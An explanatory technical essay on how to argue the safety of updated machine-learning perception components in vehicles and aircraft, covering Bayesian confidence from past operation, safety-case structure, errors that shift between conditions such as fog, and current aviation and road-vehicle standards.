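Nothing the assessor has stated rules out the possibility that an excellent old version makes a bad new one more likely. Few engineers would believe this, and Salako and colleagues agree that experience wouldn't usually support it, but the assessor still has to look for evidence that rules it out. Salako and colleagues also warn against simply choosing whichever statement of improvement gives the most favourable result.

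### Unconditional improvement

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove the effect by requiring a stronger belief, called unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe there is a probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old version's true failure rate. Learning that the old version is excellent then leaves φ unchanged, so a longer record can't make the bad pairing more likely.

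Under this condition, confidence in the new version rises steadily as the old version's failure-free record grows. It approaches a limit:

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Here n is the number of failure-free demands on the new version. Take φ = 0.9, a required bound p of 1 in 10,000, an engineering goal ε of 1 in 100,000 and n = 10,000:

0.9 × 0.905 / (0.9 × 0.905 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.96

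So the assessor can be about 96% confident that the new version meets its bound. The formula is the same as for a single component, except that φ has replaced θ. A long record lets the assessor use their confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one instead of their confidence that it meets the engineering goal. The result is therefore very sensitive to φ:

| Confidence in improvement | Confidence after 10,000 new demands | New demands needed for 95% confidence |
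|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 32,700 |
| 70% | 85% | 23,300 |
| 80% | 91% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 96% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 98% | none |

At 50%, the old record does not reduce the 30,000 demands needed in a standard test. At 90%, the developer needs little more than a quarter of them. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that at 95%, the new version could in theory enter service without any operational testing.

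The formula assumes an unlimited failure-free record, but a finite one can give nearly the same result. In the worked example, if the assessor initially gave the old version an even chance of meeting its goal, 100,000 failure-free demands would bring the result to within about a quarter of a percentage point of the formula's limit, so further service by the old version would add almost nothing.

### Where 90% could come from for a retrained model

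Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues have in mind changes such as adding a safety channel, where experience suggests that design errors rarely make the system less safe. They note that a change meant to improve an autonomous vehicle's performance may not make it safer. Similarly, a learned component's average accuracy could rise entirely because it makes fewer errors on images where errors pose no danger.

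Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had quantified confidence in improvement. For ordinary bug fixes, they suggest that an assessor might use 50% as a cautious figure, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. That figure may be too high for a learned component. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, warn that repairs to machine-learning systems might make the failure rate fluctuate with no clear downward trend.

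The developer could use their own past updates to estimate the probability that a new one is no less safe. If eight similar updates had all turned out no less safe, the simple rule of adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure would give (8 + 1) / (8 + 2), or 90%. But the developer would have to know that each of those updates was no less safe. At failure rates near 1 in 10,000, that takes tens of thousands of demands per version, and the method was supposed to avoid the need for that much data.

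Testing both versions on the same demands gives more direct evidence. Of the two updates compared earlier, A corrected 30 misses and added 10, while B corrected 90 and added 70. An assessor who started with no view about whether gains or losses were more common would be 99.9% confident that A was an improvement and about 94% confident that B was. Both figures hold only for the mix of conditions in the test.

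That detector, however, missed 1% of signs, so there were plenty of misses to compare. The limiting formula assumes that the old version has never failed. If the test demands come from its failure-free record, an update has no failures to correct and can only add new ones. The developer would have to look for improvement in a more common kind of error, such as misses on single images. But as the 6-of-12 example showed, a network can miss fewer images on average while the system misses more signs.

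Even a well-supported 90% may hold only under certain conditions. Salako and colleagues describe a replacement built to the same requirements by a better process. The replacement is probably more reliable, but the old system might have been an unusually good result of the weaker process. Much the same is true of a network retrained from scratch, because random choices in training affect which errors it makes.

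Suppose the old training method produces a good network half the time and a poor one otherwise, and the new method produces a good one 70% of the time. Before anyone uses the old network, there is an 85% chance that the new one is no worse. Once a long failure-free record shows that the old network is good, the new one is no worse only if it is good too, and the chance of that is 70%. After 10,000 new demands, an assessor who still started from 85% would claim 93% confidence, while starting from 70% gives the correct figure of 85%.

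Repairing a few weights is closer to fixing a known defect, because most of the old network remains. If the old network was unusually good, the repaired one will probably keep much of that quality. Unconditional improvement is therefore easier to defend in this case, although the repairs described earlier often corrected very few errors.

With a perception component, the developer can also use the old record without claiming that the new version is better. If the developer kept the sensor recordings, they can run the new version on them. The old version handled every demand correctly, so its answers can serve as labels, and any demand that the new version answers differently needs checking as a possible new failure. A new version that handles 100,000 independent recorded demands without failure has passed a much longer test than the standard 30,000. The recordings must not have been used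 to train or select the new version, and the sensors must be the same. Replay suits a system that issues alerts better than one that steers or brakes.

### Records with failures and mixed conditions

Developers often retrain a network because it has failed in service, but the 2021 and 2022 results cover only failure-free records, and Salako and colleagues leave failures in the old version to future work. An assessor can still calculate a minimum confidence in the new version if unconditional improvement holds. For example, if they are 95% confident that the old version meets the bound, after accounting for its failures, and 90% confident that the new one is no worse, then before testing the new version they can be at least 85.5% (0.95 × 0.9) confident that it meets the bound.

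The record also has to show what kind of failure occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when records count a classifier's failures without separating misses from false alarms, claims based on them can be dangerously optimistic, even if the assessor tries to use the data conservatively. An update that trades one kind of error for the other makes this worse, because total failures can fall while the more dangerous kind becomes more common.

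Another objection comes from Popov (2025), who argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that models with a single failure rate, including conservative Bayesian inference, can be optimistic because they ignore differences between operating conditions. He estimates the failure rate in each condition separately, along with how often each condition occurs. With this approach, the predicted accident rate can rise even after the vehicle has driven without accidents.

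For example, suppose the assessor expects 1 failure in 100,000 demands in easy conditions and 1 in 1,000 in hard ones, and assumes that 1% of demands are hard. The expected average failure rate is then about 2 in 100,000. The system handles 1,000 demands without a failure, but 50 of them are hard. Fifty successes are weak evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but 50 hard demands out of 1,000 suggest that hard conditions are more common than the assessor assumed. If the true share is 5%, the expected average failure rate is about 6 in 100,000.

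The same problem affects confidence in improvement. An assessor might be 95% confident that a retrained detector is no worse in clear air but only 60% confident in fog, and a single φ would hide the difference. The old record may not help much in fog either, because few of its demands will have occurred in fog.

*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) estimates the failure rate in each condition from the whole fleet's data, and each vehicle's mix of conditions from its own driving. A claim that is true for the fleet on average can be false for a vehicle that often drives in difficult conditions. The same method would let a developer identify the vehicles or airports where an updated version's losses are likely to outweigh its gains.

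*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) returns to changes of environment and criticises the common practice of either accepting an old record in full or discarding it. In its example, an unchanged self-driving car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city, and the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. Given 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones.

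Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use the weaker claim of improvement and calculate the benefit only up to 1,000 winter scenarios. Under the 2021 formula, which rests on the same beliefs, the benefit would peak at about 2,200 scenarios and then reverse. The stronger claim might be justified because the car is the same and only the mix of scenarios has changed. If the car's failure rate in each type of scenario stays constant and the types in which it fails most become rarer in summer, its overall failure rate is no higher in summer than in winter, whatever the winter rate was. But retraining changes the failure rate in each type of scenario, and they leave software updates to future work.

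## Arguing the trade-off in a certification case

After testing an update, the developer uses a certification case to persuade a certifier to accept it. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divide such a case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the component misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000". The evidence might be a log of 15,000 test encounters with no misses, and the argument would be the statistical reasoning from the log to the claim.

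Some cases also record defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false even though the evidence looks sound. For the sign detector, one defeater is that only 15 of the 15,000 test signs were in fog. The developer can answer it with more tests, weaken the claim, or leave it open for the certifier to judge. Retraining can reopen a defeater, because the developer's answer may have depended on which errors the old network made.

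### Where accuracy, test data and operating limits enter

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. The developer works through six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a standard argument that the developer fills in with evidence. The safety case for the SMIRK pedestrian detector follows this method.

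The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in a defined environment, so the claims supporting it apply only within those operating limits. Accuracy appears in the second stage, as a performance requirement on the outputs that matter for safety. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than misreading it as 70, so a single accuracy figure is a poor requirement.

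The developer also has to write robustness requirements. In one example, a component must detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and must "perform as required" across a defined range of lighting. A network that is right 94% of the time by day and 80% at night would average 93.3% if one image in 20 were taken at night, so it would meet the accuracy requirement on average but not at night. Before training starts, the developer should settle whether the requirement applies to the average or to each lighting condition.

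Test data enter in the third stage, where the developer specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data came from a patient group that was 93.6% male. The developer keeps a separate dataset for the final verification.

If verification shows that the network misses a requirement in some conditions, the developer revisits the training, the data or the requirements. Changing a requirement is sometimes right, but it is also the easiest way to make a bad update pass, so the case should record who changed it and why. In AMLAS, the acceptable level of risk comes from the wider system's safety analysis, and AMLAS does not determine whether a gain in clear air can offset a loss in fog.

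### Combining the numbers

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, put several kinds of evidence into one calculation. Their example is a car that must not miss a stop sign, without warning, more than 20 times in 10,000. With the simplifications in their example, the requirement is:

(t + l) · (1 − o − d) + o · (1 − g) ≤ target

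Here t is the highest miss rate consistent with the test results, l is the share of wrong labels, and o is the chance that the car is outside its intended conditions. A check on the network's output flags a share d of its misses, and another check recognises a share g of the out-of-scope cases. The table adds one factor at a time.

| Factor added | Assumed value | Highest permitted t, per 10,000 |
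|---|---|---|
| Testing alone | – | 20 |
| Use outside the intended conditions | 5 in 10,000 | 15 |
| Misses that the system flags | 30% | 21 |
| Out-of-scope use that the system recognises | 49.5% | 25 |
| Wrong labels | 10 in 10,000 | 15 |

Kläs and colleagues ask for 99.99% confidence in the test result. A rate of 20 misses in 10,000 images would be 200 in 100,000 test images, but at that confidence level testing alone would allow fewer than 149. Wrong labels alone would cut that to fewer than 64. Both limits are calculated as if the images were independent.

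An update can change the 30% as well as t. The developer measured that figure by seeing which of the old network's misses the check flagged, and the new network makes different misses. If those that remain are confident errors that the check never flags, the permitted t falls from 15 to about 7 per 10,000. The developer therefore has to measure the check again after retraining.

The formula also counts the component as failing every time it is outside its intended conditions, because nobody can test those conditions representatively. If a difficult condition is excluded but not detected, every encounter with it therefore counts as a failure. Because t is an average over everything inside the limits, the formula supports a claim about the total, and another part of the case has to address how the misses are distributed.

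### Five claims about an update

A developer could make any of five claims for an update that shifts errors:

- The total failure rate is below the target.
- The total is lower than before.
- No condition is worse than before.
- No condition exceeds a fixed cap.
- The system excludes the worse condition or covers it with a fallback.

In the two-condition example, the old network misses 5 signs per 100,000 in both conditions. The new one misses almost none in ordinary conditions but 38,700 per 100,000 in dense fog at dusk, the rare condition. The target is at most 20 per 100,000. The table checks the first four claims at three frequencies of fog, using an illustrative cap of 1,000 per 100,000.

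| | Fog on 1 approach in 1,000 | Fog on 3 in 10,000 | Fog on 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed signs per 100,000, new network | 39 | 12 | 4 |
| Total below the target | False | True | True |
| Total lower than before | False | False | True |
| No condition worse | False | False | False |
| No condition above the cap | False | False | False |

Whether the claims about the total are true depends on how often there is fog, so a developer who relies on them has to prove how rare it is. The new network fails the claims about each condition at every airport, however rare fog is there. Where fog is rare enough, a developer could truthfully report a lower total for a detector that misses more than a third of signs in fog. A developer who counted images instead of signs could report a lower total at all three airports.

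Aviation practice favours a cap. The FAA guidance described earlier usually requires the analyst to assume that a condition the aeroplane is designed for will occur. Read literally, this makes the cap in fog equal to the failure-rate target.

Having to claim that no condition is worse can block a good update, even though it sounds like the safest claim. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports results for networks that estimate an aircraft's position and heading on a simulated runway. One network was trained on images from all four conditions, and four others were trained on one condition each. The results are squared errors, so they don't translate directly into failure rates.

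| Condition | Network trained for that condition | Network trained on everything |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Night | 21.6 | 15.7 |

Replacing the four separate networks with the combined one would raise the error in three of the four conditions and more than double it under cloud. But it would lower the error at night, where it was by far the largest, and reduce the average over the four conditions by about a tenth. If the other three conditions are equally common, the combined network has the lower average whenever more than about one landing in seven is at night. A cap of 20 would reject the separate networks and accept the combined one, while a rule against any worsening would do the opposite. The cap leads to the better choice here, provided the larger errors under cloud are still harmless.

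No finite test can rule out a very small increase in the failure rate, so a developer who claims that no operating condition is worse also has to choose a margin and defend it.

### An argument that could succeed

The new network can't enter service alone, but the developer could use the two-version arrangement described earlier, in which either network can confirm a sign. The old version is then a fallback in every condition, including ones that nobody has listed. A short case might read as follows:

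1. **Missed signs.** The updated system misses no sign that the certified version would have confirmed. The evidence is a review of the rule that combines the two answers, and tests showing that the old network still gives the same answers in the same time.
2. **Target.** The updated system misses fewer than 20 signs per 100,000. This follows from the first claim and from the certified version's own evidence, if the mix of conditions hasn't changed.
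3. **False alerts.** The updated system raises a false alert on fewer than 4 taxi operations in 10,000, an illustrative share of the budget for malfunctions. About 7,500 independent operations without a false alert would support this with 95% confidence.
4. **Open doubts.** The aircraft may start flying to foggier airports than those in the original evidence. Crews may also pay less attention to an alert that is more often false.

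The developer leaves the hundredfold improvement in ordinary conditions out of the case, although it is the reason for the update. Showing a rate of 0.05 missed signs per 100,000 would take about six million encounters, and the safety argument doesn't depend on the improvement. If the old version had never met the target, evidence from it would not support the second claim, and the developer would have to test the combined system.

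On aircraft whose computers can't run both networks at once, the system could use the new network normally and switch to the old one when a monitor recognises fog. With fog on one approach in 1,000, the monitor would have to recognise at least 49% of foggy approaches for the total to meet the target, and 88% for the total to be lower than before. To keep misses in fog under the cap of 1,000 per 100,000, it would have to recognise about 97.5%. It would have to recognise every foggy approach to ensure that no condition was worse than before. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor recognises at least 88% of foggy approaches takes 24 of them without a mistake, and showing 97.5% takes about 120.

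The developer could also exclude the fog from the operational design domain. If nothing stops the system from operating in fog, the worst-case assumption in Kläs and colleagues' formula adds 100 missed signs per 100,000. That is five times the target and more than the 39 the new network would miss with the fog included. To meet the target, the system would have to recognise at least 80% of foggy approaches and tell the crew that the alert is off. The hazard analysis would also have to cover the loss of the alert on those approaches.

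### How two published cases treat the remaining errors

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, built a small system called ADIMA and tried to argue its safety under two regulators' approaches. ADIMA identifies a device connected to an aircraft's computer by measuring the device's current and voltage. The prototype recognises LEDs of four colours, for cabin and emergency lighting. A classifier network names the colour, and an autoencoder network measures how unusual the readings are and rejects anything that doesn't look like a working LED.

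In the team's hazard analysis, confusing two LED colours has no safety effect, but treating another device as an LED could start a fire, which they rate as catastrophic. The classifier alone would be unacceptable because it assigned a colour to every motor and empty socket, usually with complete confidence. The case therefore relies on the autoencoder to reject such inputs first.

The autoencoder classed 14% of new LEDs as aged, which the team accepted because some new LEDs may have short lives. It also classed 16.5% of aged LEDs as new, which the team accepted because those LEDs still worked. But the requirement allows the system about 5% false positives and less than 1% false negatives when judging an LED's health. The accepted error rates are compatible with that requirement only if an aged LED that still lights counts as healthy, and a certifier would want the case to state that assumption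 openly.

There is less evidence about the more serious errors. Reporting a dead LED as intact is a major failure for the emergency lighting, but the test data included only four broken LEDs. Even a perfect result on four independent examples can rule out only a miss rate above 53%. The motor data came from 20 motors, so at best it can rule out a rate above about 14%. Other parts of the design reduce these risks, but the tests alone fall far short of showing that the targets for such failures are met.

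Luettig and colleagues tested some operating conditions separately. The classifier confused some yellow LEDs at higher temperatures. That test used only one LED of each colour, and the team left the problem for further inspection. They also recorded several defeaters in their argument. They couldn't show that their list of operating conditions was complete, that the data represented those conditions or that they had tested enough. Their case for the emergency lighting is therefore unfinished, and they marked the gaps in the published diagram.

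Paul and colleagues faced the same problem with a more dangerous function. Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown, and they assign it level A, the most demanding level. They base their argument on three "overarching properties", which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative route to certification. Intent means the specified behaviour is what people want. Correctness means the product behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means anything in the product that the specification doesn't require does no unacceptable harm.

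Even a network that meets its accuracy requirement will sometimes give a wrong answer to an ordinary input, and Paul and colleagues count this as a failure condition. The developer must handle each such condition in the component or in the system that uses its output. In their example, three cameras feed three networks, and the flight management system must announce a failure if all three position estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

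This would catch scattered errors, but not cases where three networks agree on a wrong position. That is a real possibility at night, when the combined network's error is four to six times as large as in the other conditions. None of the study's example requirements sets a limit for night. The study shows where a certification case should deal with the remaining errors, but not that this defence would be enough.

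### Net benefit and shifted risk

Some people would accept an update whenever it reduces total harm. In the regulation of self-driving cars, this idea is called positive risk balance, meaning that the cars cause less harm overall than human drivers would. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition for licensing in 2017. Kläs and colleagues list it among the criteria a developer can use to derive a failure-rate target.

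The best argument for net benefit is that delay also kills people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled different dates for introducing self-driving cars. In most of their scenarios, allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. The same reasoning applies to an update. These invented figures show yearly deaths involving one fleet of cars.

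| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 60 | 35 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 65 |

A regulator who blocks the update because it makes pedestrians worse off accepts 15 more deaths a year in total. Defenders of net benefit add that nobody chose the old version's distribution of risk for its fairness, so they see no reason to preserve it when changing it would save lives.

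Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write the UL 4600 standard, has long criticised this reasoning. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), he argues that improving average safety isn't enough if the system moves risk onto vulnerable people. In the example, pedestrian and cyclist deaths rise by half to make people in vehicles safer, and the pedestrians neither bought the car nor agreed to the exchange. Koopman also objects that society doesn't excuse drivers for running a red light just because they are careful on average, and he would hold a computer driver to the same standard.

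He also doubts that developers can know the balance in advance. Deaths are so rare per mile that developers can only forecast the benefit when they release the car. If an update shifts errors between operating conditions, the forecast is probably least reliable for the rare conditions in which the losses occur.

Defenders can correctly reply that uncertainty also affects a decision to wait, but the regulator usually has more than two options. If the developer could remove the new pedestrian risk in three months, waiting would lead to about four more deaths overall than releasing now, compared with 15 for a wait of a whole year. The developer might also release the new version only on motorways, where there are few pedestrians, or keep the old pedestrian detector running alongside the new one. The argument that delay leads to more deaths is strong only when such measures are unavailable or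 slow.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths, the old version causes 50 and the new one 70. The new version still has a positive risk balance against human drivers, but it causes 20 more deaths than the old version. A developer who cites positive risk balance for an update should therefore compare the update with the version already in use as well as with human drivers.

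The German commission also considered more than the total. It called for "at least" a reduction in harm, and it held that those who create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice uninvolved people. Kläs and colleagues likewise make two arguments in their case, one that the failure rate meets its target and one that the developer has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable. A developer who could easily have avoided the loss in fog would fail on the second argument even with a good total.

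On balance, the critics have the better case. A lower total is a good reason to want an update, but approval should also depend on a cap for each exposed group and each important condition. The critics' argument doesn't justify rejecting every update that makes some condition slightly worse, a rule that would have excluded the combined runway network. Their argument is also weaker for the taxiing aircraft than for cars, because the same crews and passengers encounter both clear air and fog. People who mostly use a foggy airport, however, would still get the losses without many of the gains.

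### What aviation rules require in late 2026

European aviation has detailed draft rules for learned components but no final ones. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, that sets out specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA expects the specifications to maintain the current level of safety. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the consultation ran for three months, and the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to each area of aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation regulators in September 2026, EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal.

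Until the rules are final, applicants work with EASA's concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, contains objectives that the agency can apply to individual projects, although EASA says they are neither definitive nor detailed guidance. EASA proposed Issue 3 in June 2026, with comments open until 12 August. It extends the guidance to more automated systems and to other techniques, including reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026).

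*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) compares the European and American approaches. It explains that under EASA's guidance, the applicant has to show that the system consistently meets its performance targets in all foreseeable conditions. That requirement fits a cap on the failure rate in each condition much better than an average across conditions. EASA's September paper also suggests that regulators ask whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA doesn't specify which tools or processes to use.

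The FAA works from individual applications. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, a level D function. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency wants evidence about the finished model, including its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to input changes and the completeness of its data. Expected error is an average, so an applicant whose model's errors differ between operating conditions would have to write separate limits for those conditions. The FAA sponsored the overarching-properties study, but the study isn't FAA policy.

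The two regulators hope to share an industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first edition to cover only levels C and D, because the committee hadn't agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA also planned to refuse level A and B learned components at first. The sign detector's level D alert would be eligible, but the runway steering system would not. The FAA was also concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers work and includes too little on evaluating the finished model. This is a serious concern for an update that shifts errors, because two networks from the same well-run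 process can fail in different conditions.

### Standards for road vehicles

Three documents matter most for cars. One is ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but a function isn't good enough for the situation. The developer looks for conditions that trigger such failures, such as low sun, and has to address both known hazardous scenarios and the risk from unknown ones. A new weakness in fog would be a known hazardous scenario, which the developer has to evaluate regardless of the component's average performance. The developer still chooses and justifies the acceptance criteria, which can include positive risk balance.

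ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, takes a similar approach to AI in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements, datasets, the assurance argument and monitoring after release. It is a "publicly available specification" (PAS), a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years.

UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. It requires developers to consider a long list of hazards and possible gaps, to track indicators that could show a claim is false while the product is in service, and to revise the case when the product changes. It doesn't set a failure rate. None of the three documents contains a numerical limit on how much an update may worsen performance in one operating condition, so the developer has to set one in the safety case, or a regulator has to set it.

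### Approving the next update

Changing certified software in aviation requires renewed certification work, which Luettig and colleagues describe as slow and expensive. They want standards to provide for continuous re-certification, because learned models need regular updates. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires an analysis of which evidence still holds even when an unchanged model is moved to different hardware. The FAA intends to start with models that don't learn in service.

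Medical regulation in the United States takes a different approach. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can release an update without a new application if the update follows the plan. If an update fails the plan's acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release the update.

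For the sign detector, such a plan could set the maximum miss rate in each condition, the limit on false alerts, and the number of fresh test signs for each. The main advantage is that the developer commits to these limits before seeing the new network's results, and so can't switch to whichever of the five claims the network satisfies.

A plan can still let errors build up slowly. If it allows the error rate in fog to rise by up to half a percentage point with each update, ten updates could raise it by five percentage points without any of them failing. The developer can prevent this by comparing every update with the version the regulator originally reviewed, or by keeping the cap on errors in each condition fixed.
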